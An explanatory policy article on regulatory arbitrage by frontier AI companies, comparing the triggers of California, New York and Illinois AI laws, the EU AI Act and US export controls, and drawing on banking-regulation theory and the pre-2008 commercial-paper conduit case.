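# Regulatory arbitrage by frontier AI developers, and how regulators react

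## What is regulatory arbitrage, and which AI rules could a developer try to escape?

Regulatory arbitrage is the restructuring or relocation of an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it, while its economic substance stays much the same. The term developed in finance, where banks and their supervisors have been outmanoeuvring one another for decades. It now comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence because governments have begun to write safety rules for frontier developers, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies have money, good lawyers and a product they can deliver over the internet, which raises the questions of whether they would move part of the business to avoid a rule they disliked and how governments would respond.

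Most moves by AI companies so far have been responses to export controls, investment review or pollution permits. These rules serve purposes other than AI safety, so a company's move in response to one of them does not show that it would also move because of a safety rule.

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) illustrate regulatory arbitrage with an example from the car industry. They recount how Chrysler designed a 2001 model to qualify as a light truck in the US, although it was in substance a small car. Light trucks faced less burdensome environmental requirements than passenger cars.

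Chrysler's design was avoidance because it followed the letter of a rule while defeating the rule's purpose. Sending the regulator false measurements would have been evasion, which breaks the rule. The line between the two is often blurry, and Yew and colleagues use an older legal term, "avoision", for conduct near it. To count as avoision, conduct must comply with the law's wording, run against its intent, and be more advantageous than ordinary compliance. Their paper is about the European Union's AI Act, and they concede that little avoidance of that law was on record in 2025, so most of their AI cases are hypotheses supported by precedents from other industries.

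From outside, relocation for ordinary business reasons can look just like avoidance. AI developers may move for cheap electricity, a quick grid connection, lower taxes or nearby customers. The useful test is whether the company would have made the same move if the rule had not existed. Outsiders can rarely answer that with confidence, since most moves have several motives and companies seldom disclose the embarrassing ones. The timing of a move helps a little, but it helps more to check whether the move changed the company's legal position. A new headquarters that leaves every duty in place is weak evidence of arbitrage, even if the chief executive complains about red tape. A company that gives up the regulated activity has not practised arbitrage either, because arbitrage requires the activity to continue.

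### The parts of a developer that can move

A frontier developer can have its data centres in one country, its staff in a second and its legal parent in a third. Some of these take much longer to relocate than others. Developers don't publish what relocation costs, so the estimates that follow are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model, are the quickest to move. A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer that in about 27 minutes, for almost no money. Security slows the transfer down, because each new copy is one more that could be stolen, and export law sometimes does too.

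Data centres are very hard to move. A site that draws a gigawatt of power costs tens of billions of dollars, most of it for chips, and takes a year or more to build, even in a hurry. A developer could ship the chips elsewhere, but not the substation or the cooling plant. A training run is much easier to move. If another site has free chips, a developer can start its next run there within weeks, or continue a half-finished run by copying over the latest saved state. Moving training therefore depends mainly on whether another site already has suitable capacity.

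Moving a handful of researchers to another country takes a few months, but moving several thousand employees can take years. Some would resign rather than move, and because AI talent is scarce, losing them may harm the developer more than the expense of the relocation packages.

Moving a developer's legal entity is mostly paperwork. Reincorporating from one US state to another takes a board decision, usually a shareholder vote, and a filing. The process lasts weeks or a few months, and the legal fees are small for a company of this size. Moving the parent company abroad is slower and can bring exit taxes and government review. "Headquarters" can mean the registered address, which moves as fast as the paperwork, or the place where the executives work, which moves only as fast as the staff.

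A developer can end public deployment in a country within days by blocking users there, though it loses the revenue from that country. Internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model without releasing it to the public, needs only the weights, chips to run them and employees with a login. The developer can move it to another data centre in days without the employees noticing. Its location is also hard to define. For example, a researcher in London may be directing a model that runs in Texas for a company registered in Delaware.

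Legal paperwork, model weights and access are therefore easy to move, while chips, power and people are hard to move. Whether an easy move lets a developer escape a law depends on the legal trigger, the fact that brings a company under that law.

### Three state laws with the same two numbers

Three US states have enacted laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. California's governor signed the first, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law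 Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. As of December 2026, only the Californian duties are in force, and the other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three share a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer faces extra duties. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy, sets it at more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same figure. It is a total number of operations, not a rate per second. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can theoretically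 perform about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly a month on 100,000 chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million.

The other threshold is revenue. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer", and most of the serious duties apply only to that group. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

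Each of these duties has its own trigger. All three laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, so a developer does not have to produce a transparency report on a model it keeps in-house. It must still produce the framework, the incident reports and the quarterly summary. These requirements close most of the gap, but the summary covers "any assessment" of internal risk, so its value depends on how seriously the developer assesses that risk.

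Restructuring a company on paper does little to escape these definitions. Because affiliates' revenue is included, a developer cannot drop below $500 million by moving its lab into a small subsidiary. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, which makes it harder to split one training project among several companies.

The laws differ most on territory. SB 53 has no clause that confines it to California, and its duties apply to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a large enough model. A commentary on JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles, predicts that California will apply the law to companies that sell AI products in the state, as it does with its other business laws. New York's section 1425 covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law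 After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could protect the law under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that restricts how far a US state may burden trade outside its borders. If so, California's broader wording may be more vulnerable to a legal challenge, and a developer with no business in California would have the strongest case.

New York's clause still covers more than models offered in the state, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers that make their models available there. It would cover a model that a company trained in a New York data centre and never offered in the state, and arguably one that employees in a Manhattan office used every day. The data centre's owner would have no duties of its own, since,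 as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, a company that only hosts or builds on other people's models is not a frontier developer.

Illinois uses similar wording for only one duty. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. The requirements for a safety framework and an annual independent audit start on 1 January 2028, and the provisions that impose them have no territorial limit of their own. The audit requirement is the first in any state.

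The penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the Illinois bill, as engrossed by the General Assembly, has the same limits. Both also add $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure, or $365,000 a year. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.002 per cent of that revenue. Moving one office, let alone a data centre, would cost more than fines on that scale. If these laws ever drive a developer out, it will be for another reason, such as the audits, the publicity or fear of stricter laws to come.

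A developer would gain even less by moving from one of these states to another. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as seemingly coordinated on purpose, and their shared definitions support that view.

### The European Union and the federal government

The EU AI Act applies to AI systems based on their links to the EU, wherever the provider is based. According to Yew and colleagues, Article 2 covers AI that a provider places on the market or puts into service in the EU, systems whose outputs people use there, and systems with an EU-based deployer. Some scholars read these provisions as a deliberate attempt to prevent arbitrage by relocation. Yew and colleagues think opportunities for arbitrage remain, but they look for them mainly in the Act's definitions and exemptions and in ways of distancing a product from the EU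 market.

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, the broad models behind chatbots and coding agents. A developer takes on these duties by placing a model on the EU market. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 51 presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties, if its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points out that the Commission can also designate smaller models. The Act is looser than the state laws on internal use. Recital 97 excludes a developer's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

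European fines are much larger. Under Article 101 the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The better-known maximum of 7 per cent or €35 million applies to prohibited uses of AI. For the same company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, enough to justify substantial restructuring if that let the company escape the rules. Yew and colleagues also cite estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some systems or models, and that it adds as much as 17 per cent to development costs. Neither figure comes from a frontier developer's accounts. For such a company, the first would be trivial and the second enormous.

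As of September 2026, the US federal government had no comprehensive AI statute, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to a model before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, also has evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS. Both arrangements depend on a company's consent, so a company can avoid them by declining, without moving anything to another jurisdiction.

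Developers are formally free to refuse a request under the voluntary system, but refusing may be risky because the government can use export controls to cut off their best models from every user who is not a US citizen. An export control is a rule that requires government permission before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or people. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

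The older and larger set of export controls covers advanced chips. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Since October 2023, for chips, it has also depended on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so individuals who go beyond lawful avoidance into evasion can face personal penalties that the state AI laws don't impose.

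| Law | Legal trigger | What would a company have to move to escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in group revenue. No territorial clause. | Probably all its business in California, sales included. A new headquarters alone would not do it. |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same two numbers, for a model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. | Training, internal operation and customers, all out of New York. |
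| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028) | The same two numbers. The disclosure filing also requires some development, deployment or operation in Illinois. | For the filing, all activity in Illinois. For the other duties, probably the same as in California. |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026) | Placing a model on the EU market; presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations. | Its sales. It would have to keep the model off the EU market. |
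| US pre-release access framework (since June 2026) | The company's consent. | Nothing. It can decline. |
| US export controls | The item, its destination, its recipient and its use; for advanced chips, also the headquarters of the buyer's parent. | For a foreign chip buyer, the place of use and possibly the parent company. For a US developer, moving a controlled item abroad is itself an export. |

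### Sales triggers and location triggers

Suppose a Californian developer reincorporated in Singapore, moved its chief executive there and kept selling to the same customers. Its EU obligations would not change, because it would still be placing its models on the EU market. New York's law would still apply because the developer would still be deploying its models there, and the Illinois filing duty would also remain. California would very likely continue to assert its law. The company would have spent a year and a large sum on lawyers and tax, and would still owe the same documents to the same offices. To escape a law that attaches to sales, the developer would have to give up those sales, wherever its headquarters were.

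When a law attaches to a location, however, a developer can end the duty by moving the part of its business that the law covers. The same chip may need a licence for a data centre in one country but not in another, and an air-pollution permit for gas turbines applies to the site where they stand. Moving may cost little for a company that rents its computing power, but it costs tens of billions of dollars for one that has just built a gigawatt of its own capacity.

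Several of these laws combine the two kinds of trigger, so a developer gains nothing by avoiding only one. Moving a training run from New York to Texas removes the "developed" ground in section 1425, but the "deployed" ground still applies as long as New Yorkers can use the model. The move would help only with a model that the company never meant to offer in New York and that nobody operated from an office there.

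Sales triggers can be hard to enforce because a regulator may never collect a fine from a foreign company with no staff, bank account or property within its reach. The regulator can still close its market to the company, and that threat is probably enough to make a developer comply if it earns its revenue from hundreds of millions of users in rich countries. The threat would be much weaker against a developer that gave its weights away for free or kept its best models for its own use.

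## Why do avoidance and new regulation follow each other in cycles?

A legislature writes a law's triggers once, and the companies the law covers then have years to study them. When enough companies have found ways to avoid it, the legislature or an agency writes another rule, and the companies study that one too. The economist Edward Kane described this cycle in a series of papers on banking that began in 1977. He called it the regulatory dialectic, after Hegel's scheme of thesis, antithesis and synthesis, in which settling one conflict starts the next.

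### Kane's regulatory dialectic

Kane (2012), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, says a firm can respond to the burden of a rule by complying with it, evading it or avoiding it. Kane compares firms that avoid rules to a clever child who looks for loopholes in household rules. Parents have an advantage over governments because they can punish avoidance as if it were disobedience, and their children can't vote them out.

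When firms avoid a rule, business moves to where it doesn't apply. Regulators eventually notice and extend the old rule or write a new one. The new rule has its own burdens and gaps, so firms look for ways around it, in a market already changed by earlier rounds. Shadow banks, which provide bank-like services outside bank regulation, are one product of this process.

Kane sorts the moves in this game into three types. Regulators adjust the rules. Firms quickly and inventively soften the burden through lobbying, disinformation and avoidance. Regulators then reregulate, usually slowly. Kane claims that the game "has no stationary equilibrium", meaning that rules and business practices never reach a point where everyone is content to leave them alone. The players differ in information, incentives and skill, and none of them can list all the possible moves in advance.

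Kane argues for this claim verbally rather than proving it from a formal model. The claim is more convincing for a whole industry than for any single rule, since firms will obey a rule for decades if avoiding it costs more than complying.

The cycle also depends on firms adapting faster than regulators. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, hypothesised that bank managers adapt more efficiently than the agencies that regulate them when technology and markets are changing quickly and unpredictably. Innovation can then overwhelm the traditional rules. Kane assumed this difference in speed to explain the 1960s and 1970s and did not measure it. Still, technical change in AI in 2026 is at least as rapid and unpredictable as it was in banking then.

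Kane's other work gives reasons for the difference. Regulators serve fairly short terms, so temporary fixes appeal to them. They are also reluctant to close a loophole before they understand its effects. Kane (2008), in *Regulation and Supervision*, adds that the law protects regulated firms by requiring an agency to consult them, meet a burden of proof before it penalises them, and then defend its decision on appeal. These requirements exist for good reasons, but each takes time to meet.

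Conflicts within or between agencies can also delay new regulation. Kane writes in *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*, a chapter from the 1980s, that an agency wants the firms it oversees to win business from outsiders but also cares how that business is divided among them. It reregulates more slowly when an innovation helps with one aim and hurts the other. Sometimes a rival agency opposes the change. Bank regulators might have wanted to stop the growth of money market funds, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversaw the funds, opposed their attempts to get the legal authority.

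The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the 2008 financial crisis, required eleven federal agencies to carry out 243 rulemakings and 67 studies, as *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* recounts. A bank needed only its managers' approval and a good law firm to avoid one of the resulting rules.

Delay also makes loopholes harder to close. Kane's example is a network that split large deposits among many banks so that each piece stayed under the limit for federal deposit insurance. One depositor could get as much as $50 million of cover this way, and more than 3,000 institutions had joined by Kane's last count. Kane writes that heavy use of a loophole creates the equivalent of "a squatters right", because authorities are reluctant to take away something so many people rely on. A regulator who waits therefore has to deal with an industry and its customers rather than a few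 innovators.

The delay can be dangerous as well as unfair. Garriga (2017), in *Regulatory lags, liberalization, and vulnerability to banking crises*, argues that when regulators are slow to revise safety rules, banks can take up risky behaviour and a banking crisis becomes more likely, though the effect depends on how far a country has liberalised its financial market.

### Reform after a crisis, then relapse

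Kane mostly explains how firms get round a rule that remains in force, while John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, explains why the rule itself often weakens. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) builds on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small, cohesive groups usually defeat large, scattered ones in politics. Banks are few, rich and well organised, but investors and taxpayers are numerous and each has little reason to spend time on financial regulation.

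A crisis briefly reverses this advantage. The public is angry, so "political entrepreneurs" find it worthwhile to organise people who would normally stay out of politics, and they get a law passed. Then public attention moves elsewhere while the banks' lobbyists keep working, so agencies hedge as they implement the law and enforce it timidly, and the legislature eventually cuts it back. Coffee calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

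*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) describes a later part of the cycle, when regulation was loosened. Dodd-Frank had told regulators to curb bonuses that reward excessive risk. According to Coffee, agencies proposed rules in 2011 and new ones in 2016, but adopted neither. Congress also raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee thinks $50 billion was probably too low, but points out that Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, would have been above the old threshold and below the new one.

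The speed of the retreat surprised Coffee more than the retreat itself. The US securities laws of the 1930s went largely unchanged for about half a century, while Dodd-Frank stayed intact for a few years at most. Europe was slower to reform but did not reverse course in the same way. Coffee tentatively attributes this difference to the fact that one party can control the US Congress, whereas no single party or election can take over the European Union, so lobbyists there cannot get their way by winning in one place.

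Coffee's critics question both how this cycle starts and its value. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes that crises tend to drive financial laws. It finds that a wide range of events has led to them, usually with one determined sponsor and a temporary coalition. That finding weakens the idea that reform must wait for a disaster. It weakens the second half of Coffee's account less, because a temporary coalition will also break up.

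Other scholars think laws passed after a crash are so poorly made that their erosion is welcome. Coffee accepts that hurried laws can go too far. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, led to audits of internal controls that cost smaller companies too much, and regulators and Congress soon cut the requirement back. But he argues that such flaws usually disappear quickly, and that the larger, lasting problem is that no well-organised group defends the public against systemic risk.

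Because strict rules tend to be loosened later, a company facing a strict new law has a reason to wait. It can comply at minimum cost, lobby, and expect the burden to shrink. Moving to another jurisdiction makes sense only if it is better for the company than both waiting and complying fully.

### When does moving pay?

In the 1980s chapter, Kane gives a simple test for rules that keep firms out of a market. Such a rule works only if getting round it costs a firm more than the extra profit on the other side. The same comparison, extended to a company that is thinking of relocating, gives this condition for moving:

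s × T > K + M + qF

- s is the yearly saving from escaping the rule.
- T is the number of years until regulators catch up and the saving ends.
- K is the one-off cost of moving.
- M is the profit on sales that the company loses because it moved.
- q is the chance of punishment.
- F is the cost of that punishment, including any retaliation by the government.

Suppose a developer would save $200 million a year by moving its training abroad. The move would cost $300 million, and lost sales would cost another $250 million. A one in ten chance of a $500 million penalty adds an expected $50 million. These numbers and the variations in the table, which is in millions of dollars, are invented.

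| Invented case | s × T | K + M + qF | Does moving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators take four years | 200 × 4 = 800 | 300 + 250 + 50 = 600 | Yes, by 200 |
| Regulators take two years | 200 × 2 = 400 | 300 + 250 + 50 = 600 | No, it loses 200 |
| Four years, with a penalty five times as large | 200 × 4 = 800 | 300 + 250 + 250 = 800 | It breaks even |
| Two years, but the developer already has a site abroad | 200 × 2 = 400 | 50 + 250 + 50 = 350 | Yes, by 50 |

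The developer needs three years of savings to recover its costs, so a regulator that usually closes gaps in two years deters it from moving more reliably than one that takes four years and multiplies the penalty by five. Penalties matter even less when the avoidance is lawful, because q is then close to zero. The choice depends on the T that the developer expects, so a regulator needs a reputation for speed before the developer decides.

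The last row helps explain why one round of avoidance leads to another. After the first move, the developer has a foreign site, staff who know how to run it and lawyers who know the local rules. Its next move therefore costs little, and a regulator that takes two years to respond, which would have been fast enough to stop the first move, is now too slow. Kane makes a similar point about banks, for which technology had steadily lowered the cost of getting around restrictions over the previous twenty years.

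Coffee's relapse can also shorten T. If the home government is likely to repeal the rule in two years, a developer that moves can expect the saving to last only two years, just as if regulators had caught up by then. Expected relapse therefore makes relocation less attractive, though repeal would still leave the people the rule was meant to protect without its protection.

A sales trigger makes M large in the condition, because the developer has to leave the market to avoid the rule. If that market earns it $1 billion a year, lost sales exceed the $200 million saving every year, so no value of T is large enough to meet the condition. With a location trigger, M may be zero.

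### A game between two regulators

The government of the place a developer moves to also makes choices. *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001) models bank regulators who care about their banks' profits as well as the stability and efficiency of their banking system. Each regulator sets its policy independently, but that policy also affects the other country. In a simplified version, two countries, A and B, each choose strict or light rules. The payoffs are invented, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

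| | B is strict | B is light |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is light | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 from light rules and 3 from strict ones, because light rules attract firms' business to A while part of the risk falls on B. If B is light, A gets 2 from light rules and 1 from strict ones. A therefore prefers light rules whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both choose light rules and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the logic behind the phrase "race to the bottom".

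A binding common standard would move both countries to strict rules. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006), in *Competition among regulators and credit market integration*, find that competing regulators set standards too low, but that members of a regulatory union lose flexibility if the same standard must apply everywhere. Suppose this loss is worth 0.5 to each country. Both then get 2.5, more than the 2 they get without the union, so they should join. If B loses 1.5, because its industry or its tolerance for risk is very different from A's, it gets 1.5 from the union and stays out.

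In the 2001 paper, the gain from a common regulator grows as markets become more integrated, and the disadvantage shrinks as the countries become more alike. In the table, weak integration would mean few firms cross the border, so undercutting a strict neighbour might bring A only 2.5, and A would have no reason to do it.

Model weights and online access cross borders easily, which by this reasoning makes a common AI standard valuable. But countries are less likely to be in similar positions, because only a few are home to a frontier developer, and a government without one may see light rules as a way to attract one. The table also covers a single round, whereas real governments deal with each other for decades. If one undercuts the others, they can loosen their own rules in response, and that prospect may keep governments stricter than the model predicts.

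### Can avoidance make rules better?

Lowering a standard is a loss only if the higher one was worth having, and much avoidance has exposed rules that were not. American law once capped the interest that banks could pay on savings, so when inflation rose above the cap, savings left in banks lost value every year. Money market funds were outside the cap and offered savers market rates. *The Case for Banking Deregulation*, an advocacy paper from the Heritage Foundation, reports that the funds grew from $4 billion in 1978 to $185 billion at the end of 1981. The magazine *Regulation* reported in 1981 that banks and savings institutions wanted the government to hamper the funds precisely because the funds paid small savers a market rate.

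In the 1980s chapter, Kane argued that competition between regulators has benefits, and called it "a grave conceptual error" to see it as merely a "competition in laxity". With several regulators, society can try several solutions to a problem instead of relying on one agency's judgement. A poor regulator loses firms, and with them budget and standing. Competition also moderates the overly severe rules that tend to follow a scandal. *How Offshore Financial Competition Disciplines Exit Resistance by Incentive-Conflicted Bank Regulators* extends the argument across borders, arguing that where officials prop up insolvent banks, depositors who can switch to foreign banks expose the losses sooner.

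This is a serious objection to treating every departure as a failure of regulation, but it is strongest when the rule was hurting the people who leave. The interest cap hurt savers, so their exit was good evidence against it. A safety rule, however, mainly protects people outside the transaction. A developer and its customers could both prefer a jurisdiction with lighter rules while the risk of an accident fell on others, who had no say in the move.

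Kane's case for competition had a similar limit. Kane conceded in the chapter that the new financial firms would have been an unambiguous gain if part of their advantage had not come from government guarantees priced too low for the risk. By 2008 Kane wrote that offshore competition could reinforce bad regulation as well as weaken it, and that it had encouraged supervisors to leave much of their work to credit-rating firms. In 2012 Kane listed the money market funds among the shadow banks, four years after the government had set up emergency lending facilities to support them.

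The relocation condition does not distinguish good departures from bad ones. A pointless form and a useful safety audit both add to s, and the saving from moving to escape either looks the same in a developer's accounts.

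## What did banks do when capital rules tightened?

Bank capital rules have gone through a full reaction cycle since Kane began writing about the regulatory dialectic, and researchers can trace it almost dollar by dollar. A capital requirement sets the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners, who bear losses first. Suppose a bank lends $100, using $92 from depositors and other lenders and $8 from shareholders. If $5 of the loans go bad, the shareholders absorb the whole loss. If $10 go bad, the shareholders lose all $8 and the bank is $2 short of what it owes its depositors and other lenders.

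Banks generally want to fund themselves with less shareholder money, or equity, than regulators would like. Shareholders are repaid last, so they expect a higher return than lenders do, and interest on debt is usually tax-deductible. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) reviews a large body of evidence that equity is a costly way to fund a bank, though it notes that some economists doubt the difference is large. The extra cost of equity, whatever its size, is the saving s in the condition for when moving pays.

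### The 8 per cent rule

By the 1980s, supervisors in the main financial centres worried that banks had too little capital, and that a country that acted alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the committee's members wanted to halt the erosion of capital standards and remove a source of unequal competition. In 1988 the committee therefore published *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, which bankers call the Basel Accord. Supervisors from twelve countries agreed that, by the end of 1992, international banks should have capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. At least half of that capital had to be core capital, mainly shareholders' equity and published reserves.

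A risk weight scales an asset up or down according to how likely the asset is to lose money. The capital a bank needs for an asset is the asset's amount times its risk weight times 8 per cent.

| Asset worth $100 | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to the central government of a rich (OECD) country | 0% | $0 |
| Loan to a bank based in an OECD country | 20% | $1.60 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $4 |
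| Loan to a private company | 100% | $8 |

With $8 of capital, a bank could lend $100 to companies, $200 to homeowners or $500 to other banks. The Basel Committee admitted that these risk weights were crude. A $100 loan to the safest company in the country needed $8 of capital, and so did one to a company about to go under. Since the safe loan earned less interest for the same capital, a bank had a reason to get it off its books and keep the risky one.

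The supervisors knew about a simpler measure, the gearing ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk. They preferred risk weights, partly because a gearing ratio would discourage banks from holding safe assets and partly because weights made it easier to include promises that don't appear on a bank's balance sheet, such as a guarantee of someone else's debt, which the bank may have to pay later. The accord turned these promises into loan equivalents by multiplying them by a "conversion factor". A guarantee of a debt counted in full, and a commitment to lend for more than a year counted at 50 per cent. A commitment of up to one year counted at zero because the committee thought the risk was too small to include.

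A bank can renew a one-year commitment every year, however, and keep it going indefinitely.

### Moving the loans and keeping the risk

An asset-backed commercial paper conduit is a shell company that a bank sets up to hold loans and securities. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, describe how conduits worked before the 2008 crisis. A typical conduit bought assets that would take three to five years to pay off. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, a short-term IOU that usually fell due within 30 days, mainly to money market funds. When the paper fell due, the conduit repaid it by selling new paper. Like a bank that funds long-term loans with deposits, the conduit could lose its short-term funding, because investors might stop buying new paper.

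Money market funds wouldn't have bought commercial paper from an anonymous shell company without some protection, so the bank behind the conduit promised to repay them if the conduit couldn't. Under a credit guarantee, the bank paid even if the assets had defaulted. Regulators treated that like owning the assets and required full capital. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank paid only if the assets were not in default, and regulators treated this as help with a temporary shortage of cash.

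Banks then defined default so that a pool of loans would almost never meet the definition before investors could get their money back. For example, a pool might count as in default only when its delinquency rate passed a set level. Delinquency rates move slowly, while the paper fell due in days or weeks, so investors could notice problems and collect from the bank before the guarantee lapsed. The liquidity guarantee therefore covered nearly the same losses as a credit guarantee. This was avoidance rather than evasion, and it left banks with the risk but without the capital that a credit guarantee would have required.

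The next table shows how much capital American rules required for $100 of ordinary corporate loans, before and after a change that took effect on 30 September 2004.

| Where the loans are | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | $8 | $8 |
| In a conduit, with a credit guarantee | $8 | $8 |
| In a conduit, with a liquidity guarantee of more than a year | $4 | $4 |
| In a conduit, with a liquidity guarantee of a year or less | $0 | $0.80 |

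The $0.80 is $100 × 10% × 100% × 8%, where 10 per cent is the new conversion factor in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies Issue Final Rule on Capital Requirements for Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Programs* (2004). In practice the figures were a little higher, because banks usually added a credit guarantee on 5 to 10 per cent of a conduit's assets. With a 10 per cent guarantee, the total was $0.80 before the change and $1.52 after it.

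### The 2004 rule

The 2004 rule made conduits more expensive on paper, but the market took off soon afterwards because banks had expected a much stricter rule. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had hidden debt in vehicles built much like conduits, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, began a review. By the end of 2003 it had told banks to put many conduits on their balance sheets. If the bank regulators had treated conduits the same way, the charge on those $100 of loans would have risen to $8.

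Instead, the four federal agencies permanently excluded the conduits' assets from the risk-weighted total, because they thought sponsoring banks faced only limited risk from conduits (*Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance*, Federal Register, 2004). But they recognised that a bank with a liquidity guarantee "is exposed to credit risk", since it might have to buy a conduit's assets at the first sign of trouble. They had therefore proposed a conversion factor of 20 per cent for these guarantees, or $1.60 of capital per $100 guaranteed. Seven of the 13 commenters called this too high, and six of those suggested 5 to 10 per cent. One commenter warned that American banks would lose out to foreign ones. The agencies settled on 10 per cent. They expected the rule to affect about 18 banking organisations, the kind of small, well-organised group that Coffee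 describes in his account of financial politics.

American banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, the modern name for the gearing ratio. The agencies did refuse a commenter's request to leave conduit assets out of that ratio as well, so a conduit that appeared on the balance sheet would still count there.

Banks got round this by selling the first slice of losses to outsiders. Under the accounting rule, a bank could leave a conduit off its balance sheet if it sold the conduit's expected loss to an outsider. Expected loss is the chance of default multiplied by the loss if default happens, and it was tiny based on past data. Acharya and colleagues cite an estimate that the notes banks sold for this purpose equalled 0.1 per cent of conduit assets. By selling ten cents of expected loss on every $100 of assets, a bank could remove the whole $100 from its leverage ratio while keeping almost all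 the risk of a bad outcome. By 2004, Bank of America had $45.4 billion of conduits off its balance sheet and $7.7 billion on it.

### Were capital rules really the motive?

Acharya and colleagues collected the ratings reports of all 938 conduits that Moody's rated between January 2001 and December 2009. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started growing again in late 2004, after the regulators had issued their exemption and the banks had restructured. Conduits had about $650 billion of commercial paper outstanding in January 2004 and $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when their paper was the largest money market instrument in the United States, ahead of Treasury bills. Citigroup's conduits had issued $92.7 billion at the start of 2007, slightly more than the bank's core capital, and the Dutch bank ABN Amro's had issued more than twice its core capital.

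The timing alone doesn't prove much, because those were also the years of the housing boom, and money market funds wanted safe short-term paper. So Acharya and colleagues looked at which banks used conduits and what kind of guarantee they gave. Among 126 large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to total assets sponsored more conduits with liquidity guarantees. When that ratio was one standard deviation higher, conduit exposure was lower by about 40 per cent of the average. They found no such relationship for conduits with credit guarantees, which saved no capital. If banks had only wanted to invest in these assets, those with less equity should have sponsored more conduits of both kinds.

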